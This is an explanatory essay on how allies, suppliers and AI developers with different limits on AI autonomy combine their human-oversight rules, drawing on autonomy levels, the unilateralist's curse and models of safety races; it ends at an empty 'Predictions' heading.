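# Coordinating AI safety requirements among partners with different tolerance for autonomy

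## What it means for partners to differ on autonomy

Organisations that share an AI system may disagree about how much it may do without human approval. Coordinating their safety requirements means agreeing on one set of rules for that system. The partners may be allied armed forces, a supplier and its customers, or companies that develop AI. Each has an autonomy ceiling, which is the most it allows an AI system to do without human approval. Most also have oversight requirements, which are rules about what a human must approve, watch or be able to stop. When partners with different ceilings share a system, what it does without approval depends on how they combine those ceilings. If they never settled that, it depends on how engineers configured the system and how its operators behave.

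The problem arises between allies, between suppliers and customers, and between AI developers that distribute each other's products. In October 2024 the members of AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, took remote control of each other's autonomous systems, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* puts that dispute partly in the context of unsettled definitions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own models, but their cloud platforms also carry Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

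### Four levels of autonomy

Partners are easier to compare when autonomy is defined as what a system is permitted to do without a human approving it first. Four levels of permission are enough to tell most positions apart.

| Level | Who acts | Usual phrase | Nearest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human acts | Human control | None |
| 1 | The system proposes and a human approves each action | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
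| 2 | The system acts and a human can veto | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 3 | The system acts unsupervised within set bounds | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank, who ranked ten levels of automation for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The four levels in the table are close to those in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), except at the top. The guideline's highest level covers an application that acts on its own under all conditions, including errors and unexpected events. Level 3 in the table is narrower because humans set the bounds beforehand, such as an area, a period, a class of target or a spending limit. It is closer to a 2005 definition from NIST, the US standards institute, which *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025)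 quotes. Under that definition, a fully autonomous system accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention".

The "loop" is the cycle of decision and action. A human in the loop must approve before anything happens, while a human on the loop supervises and can interrupt. Just Security matches these phrases only roughly to the Pentagon's categories. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that may engage only targets an operator has selected, but the operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single tank. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank. Two allies could both write "a human approves" into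 their rules and still disagree about this case.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also imprecise, because a veto works only if the human has time to use it. If a system detects, decides and acts within about a second, the supervisor can watch but not intervene, so the system is effectively operating at level 3 even though the rule hasn't changed.

"Meaningful human control" describes the quality of the human's part, not a level of autonomy. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons propose prohibiting systems that operate without it. But the phrase has no agreed definition, and neither does the Pentagon's preferred wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US officials have described as deliberately flexible. An operator who approves fifty proposals a minute is at level 1 and may have no meaningful control, while someone who sets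 very tight bounds for a level 3 system in a place with no civilians arguably has some. A partner that demands meaningful human control has therefore stated an oversight requirement but has not yet named its ceiling.

A system's capability does not determine which of these levels it works at. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision. They illustrate this with an agent that keeps the same model, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at every level. At their lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. Higher up, the agent draws up the plan and consults the user about which literature to pursue. At their fourth level, the most instructive for partnerships, the user is an "approver" and the agent works alone except in specified risky situations, when it must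 wait for approval. In the table's terms, that agent is at level 1 for the risky actions and level 3 for everything else. A system can therefore have different ceilings for different kinds of action. Because the level is a design decision, partners can also negotiate it without replacing the model.

### Three partners, four rules

Suppose partners A, B and C share a system for protecting a harbour, and it may need to disable an unidentified drone. A's ceiling for this action is 3, so the system may act within agreed bounds with nobody watching. B's ceiling is 2, so the system may act if one of B's officers can veto. C's ceiling is 1, so a human must approve every time. A ceiling permits autonomy but doesn't require it, so A's rules also allow a human to approve the action. A accepts levels 0 to 3, B accepts 0 to 2, and C accepts 0 and 1.

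What the shared system may do then depends on the rule for combining these positions.

| Combination rule | Joint ceiling | Partners whose own ceiling it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest ceiling governs | 1 | None |
| The most permissive ceiling governs | 3 | B and C |
| The owner of the acting component governs | 3 if A's component acts, 2 if B's, 1 if C's | B and C; C; none |
| A lead partner sets the ceiling (here B, using its own) | 2 | C |

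The first row is the strictest-member rule, under which the partnership may do jointly only what every participating partner permits. Levels 0 and 1 are the only ones all three partners accept, so the joint ceiling is min(3, 2, 1) = 1. This is the only rule in the table that guarantees the system stays within every partner's ceiling, though the others may happen to do so, for instance when C leads. The rule also makes the system slower. If the drone arrives before C's officer can decide, the shared system does nothing, even though the other two partners would have let it act.

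Under the most permissive rule, permission from any one partner is enough, so the joint ceiling is max(3, 2, 1) = 3. If C leaves, the strictest ceiling rises from 1 to 2. If a fourth partner joins with a ceiling of 0, the strictest ceiling drops to 0, and the system may no longer act on its own proposals even with approval. The most permissive ceiling stays at 3 in both cases. Averaging the ceilings as a compromise has no clear meaning, because the levels are ranks and the step from approval to veto need not equal the step from veto to no supervision.

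A rule that each partner controls its own equipment works when one component does the whole job. When several components are involved, the partners must first agree on which one counts as the one that acts. Suppose C's radar detects the drone, B's software classifies it and A's jammer disables it. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, lists three candidates for responsibility in a case like this: the country that owns the weapon, the country that supplied the detection, and the commander who set the threshold when configuring the network. For the harbour, the first candidate gives a ceiling of 3 and the second gives 1.

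Having a lead partner removes that ambiguity, because everyone knows in advance who decides. The lead chooses the joint ceiling, which need not be its own. As lead, B might set it at 1 to keep C in the partnership, or at 3 if A's equipment is indispensable.

A joint limit on autonomy is a ceiling, because the system may do less than the limit but not more. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*, which proposes a way for allied machines to compute such a limit, calls it a "coalition floor" and defines it as the most conservative tier that every nation can endorse. Read literally, that would be level 0, which A, B and C all accept. The intended result is clearly the highest tier that all can endorse, level 1, and the same article later describes the lowest participating tier as setting "the ceiling". A minimum floor is the least level of safeguards that every partner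 must meet and any partner may exceed. If A, B and C agree that a human must at least approve each action, the agreement sets a floor on safeguards and a ceiling of level 1 on autonomy.

### Strict about one thing, lax about another

The partners in the harbour example can be ranked from A, the most permissive, to C, the strictest, only because the example concerns one kind of action, the use of force. Suppose it also covered tracking individuals by camera, and that A has strict privacy law and a ceiling of 1 on tracking, B stays at 2, and C has no objection to unsupervised tracking and a ceiling of 3.

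| | Disabling a drone | Tracking individuals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| Strictest ceiling for each action | 1 | 1 |
| Most permissive ceiling for each action | 3 | 3 |

Now no partner is the most permissive overall, because that would require a ceiling at least as high as everybody else's for every kind of action. A is more permissive than C about force but less permissive about surveillance. The last row shows that combining ceilings action by action can produce a policy that no partner holds. If the partners apply the most permissive ceiling for each action, the system ends up with 3 and 3, which is looser than any member's policy. If they apply the strictest, it ends up with 1 and 1, which is stricter than any of them wanted.

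Real rules vary by action in this way. Guidance on agentic AI from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, recommends human review or approval for high-impact actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That implies a low ceiling for those actions and leaves room for a higher one elsewhere. A rule can also omit a whole area. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. An ally that regulates such software may be stricter than the United States in that area, regardless of either country's position on weapons that fire by themselves.

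Partners may also differ over the tools a system can use. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback is the reverse. A cautious partner might accept level 3 for the first agent and refuse level 2 for the second, and comparing only the maximum levels each partner allows would make that position look inconsistent.

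### Declared and effective standards

A partner's declared standard is the rule it has stated. It can differ from the effective standard, which is the rule that governs what the shared system does in practice.

Declarations differ in strength. The US admiral Brad Cooper made a declaration of level 1 in a March 2026 post, writing, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). Yet US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) stressed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. An ally that relied on the admiral's words would be relying on a practice that a later commander could change without changing the policy.

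Military users can allow a system less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril, a US defence company, makes the Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself (level 3). The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop" (level 2). But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement (level 1). A partner that judged the drone by its technical specification would overestimate how much autonomy its users allow it.

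The drift has gone the other way in office software. Claude Code used to ask users by default for approval before it ran commands or modified files, which is level 1. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. The declared level does not change, but the check that justified it gets weaker. This is a company's account of a coding tool, and an officer approving a strike has far stronger reasons to concentrate than a programmer approving a file edit. But the way repetition wears down attention does not depend on the software, so a partnership that sets its joint ceiling at level 1 would want to know how many approvals an hour each officer has to give.

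Anthropic's remedy was "auto mode", which uses a software classifier to check each action instead of prompting the user. For actions that pass the check, this amounts to level 3 within bounds that the classifier enforces. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. On Claude Enterprise and on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, customers still had to switch it on, which gave administrators time to review the change. For a while, customers who never touched the settings got different levels of autonomy from the same product, depending on where they had bought it. Partners can easily overlook defaults when they compare written policies, even though defaults govern every user who does not change them.

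### Machines that connect, authorities that have not agreed

Partners can make their machines work together long before they agree on who may activate them. In the AUKUS demonstration of October 2024, operators in the United States controlled craft near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled craft off the American coast. A further exercise began in late 2025 with more than 200 people and about 30 new capabilities, including an attack drone that struck a target at range. The series helps the three countries develop common, open standards, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) also lists a shared approach to command-and-control software among the programme's aims.

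All this is technical interoperability, meaning that the machines exchange data and accept each other's commands. Such exercises do not by themselves deliver what Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, calls "authority interoperability" in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026). Partners with authority interoperability would know, before they operate together, who may authorise a shared system to act and under whose rules. Without that knowledge, one system in a formation may engage an approaching contact under one country's rules while another holds fire under a different country's, even though both systems and the data link between them are working correctly.

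Alliances managed without explicit agreement on this for a long time. Geopolitical Monitor plausibly explains that technical standards never had to record the authority to fire because a human always made the decision, under the authority of a national chain of command. NATO's legal practice also relied on national authority. Hill (2020), in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, written shortly after he left his post as NATO's legal adviser, refers to a tradition of "legal interoperability", in which the alliance does not require a single body of law and expects each state to act lawfully within its own. That works as long as each action can be attributed to one country. When C's radar, B's software and A's jammer together produce one action, three legal frameworks apply to it.

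Hill also noticed that national AI strategies shared many terms, such as "responsible" and "human control", but it was unclear whether states would apply them in the same way to a specific military use. NATO has since adopted common principles for the responsible use of AI. Oktenli objects that principles do not set thresholds, so two members can agree that a system must be accountable and governable but disagree on whether it may fire without approval.

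Oktenli objects to leaving the decision to the coalition's commander because autonomous systems exist precisely to act faster than a commander can. The objection is right about decisions made in the middle of an engagement, but it is weaker when the commander fixes the ceiling before the mission starts, which is the lead-partner rule. The dispute is then whether C will accept a ceiling that somebody else has set. Oktenli concedes that the problem is not yet a crisis.

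There are signs that partners are connecting their systems faster than they are settling their differences. NATO now uses a version of the Maven Smart System, a US platform that gathers military data and supports decisions, including decisions about targets. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, in CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026), found that NATO's version received full security accreditation in a year, while accreditation on US networks alone can take eighteen months. They judge that the main remaining obstacles to using such systems in coalitions are political or bureaucratic. Meanwhile, coalition staffs have used "enormous spreadsheets" to track national caveats, the restrictions that states place on what their own forces may do in a multinational operation.

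Joining a shared system can also change who holds authority without anyone deciding that it should. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which a national system, with its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, connects to a layer of AI software that coordinates a whole coalition. Engineers see this as an integration task, but it also changes which systems communicate with each other, and no national authority has a say. The old boundary between the systems had determined which actions each nation answered for. After the connection, partners share more information, but each finds it harder to verify that information and to oversee a system whose ownership has become unclear. This complicates any partnership that meant to let the owner's ceiling on autonomy govern.

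## The argument that the most permissive partner sets the standard

When partners connect their systems before agreeing whose ceiling governs, the loosest ceiling may end up governing by default. The argument that this is the normal outcome runs as follows:

1. Partners that share a system have different ceilings for some kind of action.
2. Any partner can take that action alone, and the consequences fall on all of them.
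3. Buyers or missions move to whichever partner imposes the fewest conditions, and the others relax their own conditions to keep their place.
4. A joint limit needs every partner's consent, and the most permissive partner withholds it.
5. Therefore the most permissive partner's ceiling becomes the effective standard.

Any one of premises 2, 3 and 4 would be enough to reach the conclusion, but each would show up differently in the partners' rules. If a partner acts alone, the others' rules stay the same but stop mattering. If partners compete for business, the strict ones rewrite their rules. If the permissive partner uses a veto, the partners adopt no joint rule.

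Premise 1 is true of most partnerships, but only for one kind of action at a time. In the harbour example, A was the most permissive partner about force and the strictest about tracking people. We can therefore check the conclusion only if it is about a specific kind of action.

### When any partner can act alone

Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse, in which harmful actions happen more often than they should because each of several well-meaning agents can act without the others.

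In their model, each of N agents wants to take an action only if its true value is positive. Nobody can observe that value, so each agent relies on an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, each agent has some probability p of making a large enough error to approve it. The probability that at least one agent approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five partners who each wrongly approve a harmful action 10% of the time, someone acts in 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% of cases, compared with 10% for a single partner.

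The bias towards action comes from the decision rule, because the outcome depends on the highest of the five estimates. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the errors lean towards caution as often as towards action. If all five partners must agree, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate instead, which creates a bias towards inaction. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, and their examples include the UN Security Council. The table assumes that each partner misjudges 10% of harmful actions and 10% of good ones, and that the errors are independent.

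| Decision rule for five partners | A harmful action goes ahead | A good action does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting, one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest, does well here. But it is hard to apply to a partnership with different ceilings, because a state that considers an action unlawful can't accept being outvoted. They also suggest deferring to existing laws, but point out that this fails across borders. Each country follows its own law, and the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. NATO's tradition of expecting each member to act lawfully under its own rules has this weakness whenever one member's action puts the others at risk.

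A partner can also correct for the curse without talking to anybody, by asking how far to trust its favourable estimate if every other partner considered the same question and declined. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 times the size of a typical estimation error when two agents could act, or the full size of that error when four could. Few officials will do that calculation, as the paper acknowledges, but they can still require a stronger case for going ahead when more partners could have acted and didn't.

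The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the partners' errors are independent. If all five partners rely on the same intelligence feed or the same supplier's test results, they tend to be wrong together. If their errors always coincide, every figure in the table becomes 10%. Requiring unanimity then adds no protection, although it appears to provide five separate checks.

The arithmetic also separates the effect of the number of partners from the effect of the loosest partner's laxity, which the argument conflates. If one of the five wrongly approves harmful actions 30% of the time and the other four stay at 10%, the probability that at least one partner acts rises from 41% to 54%. If the lax partner leaves, it falls to 34%, still more than three times the rate for one careful partner. The partner that acts on any given occasion is the one most optimistic about that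 action, which may be a partner with a strict reputation.

If A's ceiling for disabling drones is 3 and C's is 1, A will let the system fire unsupervised every time, as a matter of policy rather than through an estimation error. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post critical of the idea, observes that the curse assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good. Without that assumption, A's conduct still determines what happens, but whether the action happens too often depends on whether A or C has the better policy.

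The post's main objection is historical, citing people who did good by acting against the prevailing view. Among them are Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that universal conformity might not have improved history. But Petrov fits their framework better than the post suggests, because he blocked an action. A partnership that wants to allow interventions like his has a reason to let any partner stop the system, but that reason doesn't extend to letting any partner start it.

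### Whether one partner's laxity undoes the others' care

Premise 2 also states that the consequences fall on everybody. Whether this is true depends on how the partners' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three cases: a weakest-link outcome depends on the smallest individual contribution, a summed outcome on the total, and a best-shot outcome on the largest. A sea wall is a weakest-link case because it protects only as well as its lowest stretch, and vaccine development is a best-shot case because only one laboratory needs to succeed.

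AI partnerships contain all three. Publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is close to a weakest-link case. Once a developer posts them for download, nobody can recall the copies or ensure they receive safety updates, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains. If five developers hold similar models and one publishes its weights, the other four can no longer keep that capability contained. Accident risk is closer to a sum when several developers run dangerous experiments, because each experiment adds to the total. Safety research can be a best-shot case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "flipside" of the unilateralist's curse, in which one state finds a way to keep AI systems aligned with human aims and shares it, and other states adopt it.

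Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out who determines the result in each case. Each partner chooses an effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gains v if the shared system works. Suppose, for example, that the system works with probability 1 − e^(−x). A partner deciding alone adds effort until another unit is no longer worth its cost, at v·e^(−x) = c. The system then works with probability 1 − c/v. Three partners whose ratios of value to cost are 10, 5 and 2 would aim for 90%, 80% and 50%.

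If the outcome is weakest-link, the system works at most 50% of the time. The two careful partners also cut their effort to match the third, even without competition for customers, because anything above the minimum is wasted. If the outcome is best-shot, the system works 90% of the time and the most careful partner supplies all the effort. In Varian's model, one partner also supplies all the effort in the summed case.

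So the least motivated partner sets the level in one case and the most motivated partner in the other two. Yet weakest-link problems are in one respect the easiest to solve. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal when the weakest link decides, since each person knows that their own lapse lowers the outcome for everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, matched the theory that free riding is least in weakest-link games and greatest in best-shot ones. Varian shows that identical partners in a weakest-link case reach the best joint outcome without enforcement. The shortfall arises when partners differ, as those with unequal ceilings do.

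Varian also finds that making a partner pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right effort when the least careful partner determines the outcome. A negligence rule can produce it by setting a level of care and charging only partners that fall below it. In a partnership, that level would be a minimum requirement.

### Races in which everyone cuts safety

Premise 3, about competition, applies to autonomy because human approval takes time, so a partner that drops the approval requirement can offer a faster system. The formal models mostly describe developers racing to build powerful AI, but those developers can also gain speed by giving up safety.

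*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the simplest model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

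Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n, since each team wins one race in n. Setting gain equal to cost gives s = µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and full safety otherwise. With µ = 1, the results are:

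| Teams | Enmity | Safety level each team chooses | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The teams start out identical, and each cuts safety because of what its rivals might do, so the pressure doesn't come from one permissive team. For two teams with maximal enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when both teams know both capabilities. The leading team still wins, and its safety level equals its capability lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity level, e. A partner that is far ahead can therefore stay strict.

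In the model, how much teams cut corners depends heavily on the enmity between them. A team at e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a global disaster, an attitude unlikely among allies. At e = 0.1 and µ = 1, even five teams choose full safety. The model thus gives reason to expect more corner-cutting between hostile powers than between members of one alliance, provided that skill affects who wins the race.

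*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whatever strategy has been succeeding. Safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at a higher speed s, but an unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. When the prize is near, everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, as long as s(1 − p) is below 1. Safe behaviour spreads, however, only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1. The 3 arises because, before accounting for speed and risk, an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two encounters, the unsafe developer therefore gets three times as much.

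If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two conditions imply a dilemma when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, faster, unsafe development is also better for the group, at least if the group includes only developers. When the prize is distant and each round's earnings matter more, safe developers do better, including those who play safe first and then copy their rival's last move. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews later work which found that punishing all unsafe play suppresses useful risk-taking, and that punishing it only among developers who had voluntarily committed to safety avoids this problem.

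People in a laboratory behaved partly as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50% longer. Unsafe choices built up a risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. They had predicted that a higher maximum would lead to safer play, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' taste for risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by roughly 80%, with other conditions at their baseline. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

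That is decent evidence that people match a rival's laxity, though it comes from an unplanned analysis. The participants also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how they would have acted if one player's setback had ruined both.

### Shared danger and mutual restraint

Economists disagree about whether the risk of a shared catastrophe changes developers' incentive to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it need not. In a simplified version of the argument, a disaster costs each of two developers D and is equally likely whoever gets there first. The expected loss is therefore the same for leading and following, so it cancels when a developer compares the two. Only the prize differs, so both developers race.

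The cancellation depends on the assumption that holding back would not make the disaster less likely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms observe each other and adjust their speed continuously, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm that stops can rely on its rival wanting to survive.

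If the firms start level with each other and with safety, they do better by pacing together when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5) and α − β is 10% a year, the threshold is a 5% yearly hazard. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raised the danger, but teams in their model choose once and cannot respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic model seems the better guide for partners that deal with each other repeatedly.

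In these models, restraint by one developer helps, but not much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three laboratories in the period when AI begins to speed up AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common limit on research extends it to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. These figures are inputs and outputs of an illustrative scenario, not forecasts. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way. The permissive laboratories largely determine the outcome, though they don't force the careful one to change its rule.

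Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even when reaching it has negative expected value for them. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may delay its launch to learn from a rival's experience, so competition can produce too little deployment as well as too much.

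### Deregulating to win

Governments can relax their rules for the same reason firms do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said it was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

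Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed brings more security than the lost safeguards did. On the first condition, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. On the second, Abiri cites research suggesting that good rules can encourage innovation, though much of it concerns environmental regulation. On the third, Abiri argues that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, which also endangers the country that deregulated.

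The point about short leads can support the opposite conclusion. If rivals are only months apart, a delay of a few months for testing might cause a country to lose its lead, and a government that values being first will take that into account. Abiri's better argument is that such a brief lead is worth too little to justify permanent reductions in oversight. Either way, the article shows that deregulating to win may be unwise, not that it is rare. Premise 3 requires only that governments believe deregulating works.

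### Strict partners with large markets

A strict partner can also lead the others to raise their standards. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car exhaust. Federal law let California keep stricter limits than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose so large a market, so they built cars that met California's limits, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match. Vogel attributes this partly to the interests of producers, since a company that has paid to meet a strict rule gains if its competitors have to meet it too.

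The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar pattern, the Brussels effect, in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide even where no law requires it. The effect requires demanding conditions. The strict jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must cover something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make different versions for different places.

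That last condition is the hardest to meet for autonomy. Suppose a supplier has strict and permissive customers, and the permissive ones would pay an extra 5 million a year for a version without human approval. The supplier will sell everyone the strict version if maintaining a second one costs 8 million a year, but will make both if it costs 1 million. In software, the difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto may be just a setting. Anthropic gave the same coding agent different default levels of autonomy depending on where customers bought it. A strict partner should therefore have more influence over features that are expensive to vary, such as how a developer trains and tests a model, than over the approval setting.

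EU regulation also largely leaves out military systems, since the AI Act excludes those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU market can influence a general-purpose model that an army later adopts, but not the rules for its military use.

Threats to leave a strict market are weaker evidence than departures. OpenAI's chief executive raised the possibility of leaving the EU if its regulations proved too burdensome, according to a May 2023 Reuters report that Abiri cites, but the company stayed.

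### How often standards fall

A race to the bottom between jurisdictions requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and finds that both conditions hold only rarely. Firms choose locations for many reasons, and governments consider more than the effect of their rules on firms.

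Competition can also lead to agreement on moderate rules. *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article on the American states, argues that they tend to converge on mainstream rules. Companies like familiar regulation, compatible rules are more useful to everyone, and a state that stays near the mainstream is less likely to provoke federal intervention. Allies have similar reasons to avoid the extremes, since an unusual rule makes a partner harder to operate with.

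Some of this evidence comes from places where a higher authority already prevented the worst outcomes. The legal scholar Peter Swire accepted that critics had found real faults in earlier claims about a race to the bottom in environmental law, but he argued that competition between states would probably fail in significant ways if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. If he is right, races are rare in American data partly because of those minimums, and their rarity is less reassuring for partners without a common authority.

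Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, but they seldom do so by skipping safety tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who can refuse approval, the threat of lawsuits, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. It finds these pressures weak or missing for most AI products. Customers in particular struggle to judge how safe an AI system is, so a supplier gets little reward for being stricter.

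The two conditions in Carruthers and Lamoreaux carry over easily to suppliers and missions. Buyers must leave because of a restriction, and suppliers must relax the restriction to keep them. The first condition is easier to meet when changing supplier means switching models rather than moving a factory. Military buyers switch more slowly because a replacement system needs its own security accreditation. But the Pentagon buys from several AI companies, so it can turn to another if one insists on its restrictions. The second condition depends on how much the supplier values the restriction, and some will lose the contract rather than give it up.

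### Consent, and what happens without it

Premise 4 is true of many partnerships, but a requirement of unanimous consent can favour either side, depending on what happens when the partners fail to agree. If the harbour system stays switched off until A, B and C agree on its rules, C can insist on human approval, because nothing runs without C's consent. If each partner instead runs its own equipment under its own rules until they agree, A can refuse any limit and carry on at level 3. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, each state keeps its own policy if the states fail to agree.

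The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse applies to limits as well as to actions. If five partners must all agree to a worthwhile limit and each wrongly rejects it 10% of the time, it fails in 41% of cases. With 32 members, as in NATO, it would fail in 97%. Those figures overstate the risk of failure in a real negotiation, where the parties revise a text until the doubters can accept it. However, one way to win over the most permissive partner is to weaken the limit until it no longer affects what that partner does.

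Whether A withholds consent depends on its alternatives. Say A values unsupervised operation at 3 and access to C's radar at 5. If C refuses to connect the radar without human approval, A accepts that condition. If A had its own radar and valued access to C's at only 1, it would refuse. The partner that the others can't replace has the bargaining advantage, whether it is strict or permissive.

The strict partner also has an advantage that the argument overlooks. C would break its own rules, and may act unlawfully, if it accepted unsupervised fire, while A would lose speed but break none of its rules by accepting human approval. When both sides want the partnership and neither can easily replace the other, C's position should therefore be harder to move.

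Partners that can't persuade A may also agree to a limit without A. This works if the signatories get most of the benefit, as when C's forces want assurance about the systems operating beside them. It does little for a weakest-link problem such as published model weights, because A can still allow publication.

### Predictions

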